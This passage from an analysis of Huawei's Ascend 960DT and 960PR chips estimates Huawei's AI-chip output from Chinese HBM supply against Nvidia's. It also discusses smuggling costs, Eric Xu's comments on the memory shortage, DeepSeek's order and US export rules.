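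### Two more years on Chinese memory

For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, and assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, will make a tenth as much, all for Huawei. CXMT also supplies Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which design their own AI chips, so Epoch AI reduces Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM each year.

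| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers a month, at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

The model also assumes that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, the share would be 3.2%. The confidence intervals are wide, but Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei at every point within them.

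The cause of the gap in total computing power changes between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the combined gap is still about 100 times. More Chinese HBM would therefore help Huawei a great deal without bringing it close to Nvidia.

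Smuggling would not close the gap either. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considered smuggling on that scale implausible because it would cost over $40 billion. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost around $300 billion.

### How the 960DT and 960PR change the calculation

The 960DT has twice the computing speed and twice the memory of the 950DT, so it provides the same computing power per gigabyte of scarce HBM. The table compares the 960DT with the full 950DT and the 96 GB version in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD.

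| | Memory | FP8 speed per GB | Memory bandwidth per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, as announced | 144 GB | 6.9 TFLOPS | 28 GB/s |
| 950DT, as sold | 96 GB | 9.6 TFLOPS | 42 GB/s |
| 960DT, target | 288 GB | 6.9 TFLOPS | 33 GB/s |
| 960DT, if cut to 192 GB | 192 GB | 10.4 TFLOPS | 50 GB/s |

Each 960DT with full memory uses as much HBM as three of the 950DTs Huawei now sells. If memory is the only limit, switching from the 950DT to the 960DT would reduce the total FP8 computing power of the chips Huawei can make by more than a quarter, and their total bandwidth by a fifth. Customers would need fewer chips, links and cabinets for the same work, but the earlier launch would not increase China's supply of computing power. Huawei could avoid this loss by selling a 192 GB version with the same speed and bandwidth, and its choices with the 950DT make that quite likely.

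Epoch AI's inputs also imply a rough upper limit on 960DT production in 2027. If CXMT's HBM capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures and yields stay the same, Huawei would get 3.3 to 3.8 times as much Chinese HBM for chips finished in 2027 as in 2026. If Huawei made no more 950DTs, that would be enough for 260,000 to 300,000 full 960DTs, which would fill 63 to 73 Atlas 960E pods. The 512,000-chip cluster that Huawei's network design allows would take well over a year's supply.

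The 960PR could change the supply outlook more, because its memory is probably not HBM. Like the 950PR, it has only 12.5 GB/s of bandwidth per gigabyte of capacity, half as much as the 910C, which uses old HBM2E. Huawei could run HBM far below its normal speed, perhaps to use stacks that fail tests at higher speeds, but it would be strange to plan a product that wastes scarce memory this way.

Epoch AI considered this possibility but saw no sign of it in Huawei's roadmap, which listed only one 960 at the time. If the 960PR does use cheaper memory, its production would add to the 1% figure. Each 960PR is equivalent to about one H100 in FP8. If Huawei made 750,000 of them in 2028, the same as the number of 950PRs planned for 2026, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents to the million from Chinese HBM. That would raise Huawei's output from 1% to about 1.8% of Nvidia's, or to about 2.5%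 counting the 960PR's faster FP4.

These gains would be mainly in prefill, which suits the chip, and would do little to ease the shortage of chips for decode and training. The cheaper memory isn't plentiful either. The 950PR's price has risen by about 30% since January 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory*, and a 960PR needs 50% more memory than a 950PR. It will also need more logic silicon if Huawei gives it extra FP4 units, so SMIC's capacity could matter more for the 960PR than for the 960DT.

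### Xu's account of the shortage

In the interview 界面新闻 published on 6 October 2026, Eric Xu said that Huawei's future in AI training depends more on how many chips it can supply than on how hard it promotes them. He urged Huawei's suppliers to expand faster. He also said that Ascend had probably passed Nvidia in China, though he admitted that Nvidia's share there is hard to measure.

Xu said the shortage was worldwide. No one had prepared for such a surge in AI demand, he said, and makers of memory and optical modules could charge high prices because they could not keep up. He expected global supply and demand to balance around 2029 and thought China might take somewhat longer. On that timetable, Huawei will sell both the 960 and the 970 during the shortage, and the 980 may also launch before it ends.

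His explanation leaves out the export controls. Memory is scarce everywhere, but Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay for HBM, according to the Reuters story carried by WDEZ. A global shortage alone would not produce that gap. The controls are also the obvious reason why supply would catch up with demand later in China than in the rest of the world.

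Customers were using 950DTs by the autumn, but the known installations were small, which fits Xu's statement that these SuperPoDs were still in testing better than the keynote's claim of commercial use at scale. China Telecom's Shanghai branch and Huawei started a liquid-cooled 950DT cluster with room for 1,024 chips in September, and another started in Shantou, on China's southern coast, in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 cards at the price Huawei was quoting.

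The 950DT was running in its first customer cluster at least three months before the turn of the year, when Huawei expected volume supply to begin. If the 960DT reaches a similar stage by the end of March 2027 and follows the same timeline, volume supply would begin in the summer at the earliest, still ahead of the original fourth-quarter date. But the 950DT will only just have reached volume production, and the two chips will compete for packaging capacity. They will also compete for memory unless Huawei uses Korean HBM for one and Chinese HBM for the other.

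### Orders and export rules since September

DeepSeek plans to order 160,000 950DTs, the largest known Ascend order from a named AI company. It wants more chips than Huawei can supply, and the order may take over a year to fill, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Сизов (2026) in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. One of Bloomberg's sources said that a shortage of parts such as advanced memory would limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands in 2026, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000.

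Huawei is also deploying a 256,000-chip cluster. If that cluster uses 950DTs too, it and DeepSeek's cluster would together need 416,000 of them, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. Many of the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2027 may therefore already have buyers.

DeepSeek could ask for 960DTs instead, but it would gain little total capacity. The memory in 160,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs would be enough for about 53,000 full 960DTs, which would have a fifth less total bandwidth than the 950DTs. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, DeepSeek plans to use the 950DTs only to run its models, so it needs total bandwidth most. A laboratory that wants to train on Ascend has more reason to wait for the 960DT, which would let it split a model across fewer chips.

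By early December 2026, no company had announced an order for either 960 chip, and Huawei had not announced a delay. Huawei has reportedly asked customers to find their own HBM, which suggests that it is already discussing 960DT sales. That arrangement would favor large companies with money and contacts abroad, but would leave them with much of the legal risk.

Foreign customers will probably get few of the chips. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, but Xu said Chinese customers come first and exports are very small. The Shantou cluster serves foreign users without hardware exports. It stands where undersea cables come ashore, processes their requests in China and sends back the results.

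In November 2026 the US restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips, which many had rented in data centers abroad. This has added to demand for Ascends as companies lose access to rented Nvidia chips, but it does not help Huawei make more Ascends. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the restriction would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up development of Chinese alternatives, ServerNews reports.

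A change to the HBM rules would affect the 960 more directly. If Washington judged chip packages by their memory as well as their processors, it would close the route that the smuggler described. The 960PR would probably be unaffected, but if the 960DT does depend on Korean HBM3E, Huawei would have to wait for CXMT's yields and speeds to improve or accept a slower chip.
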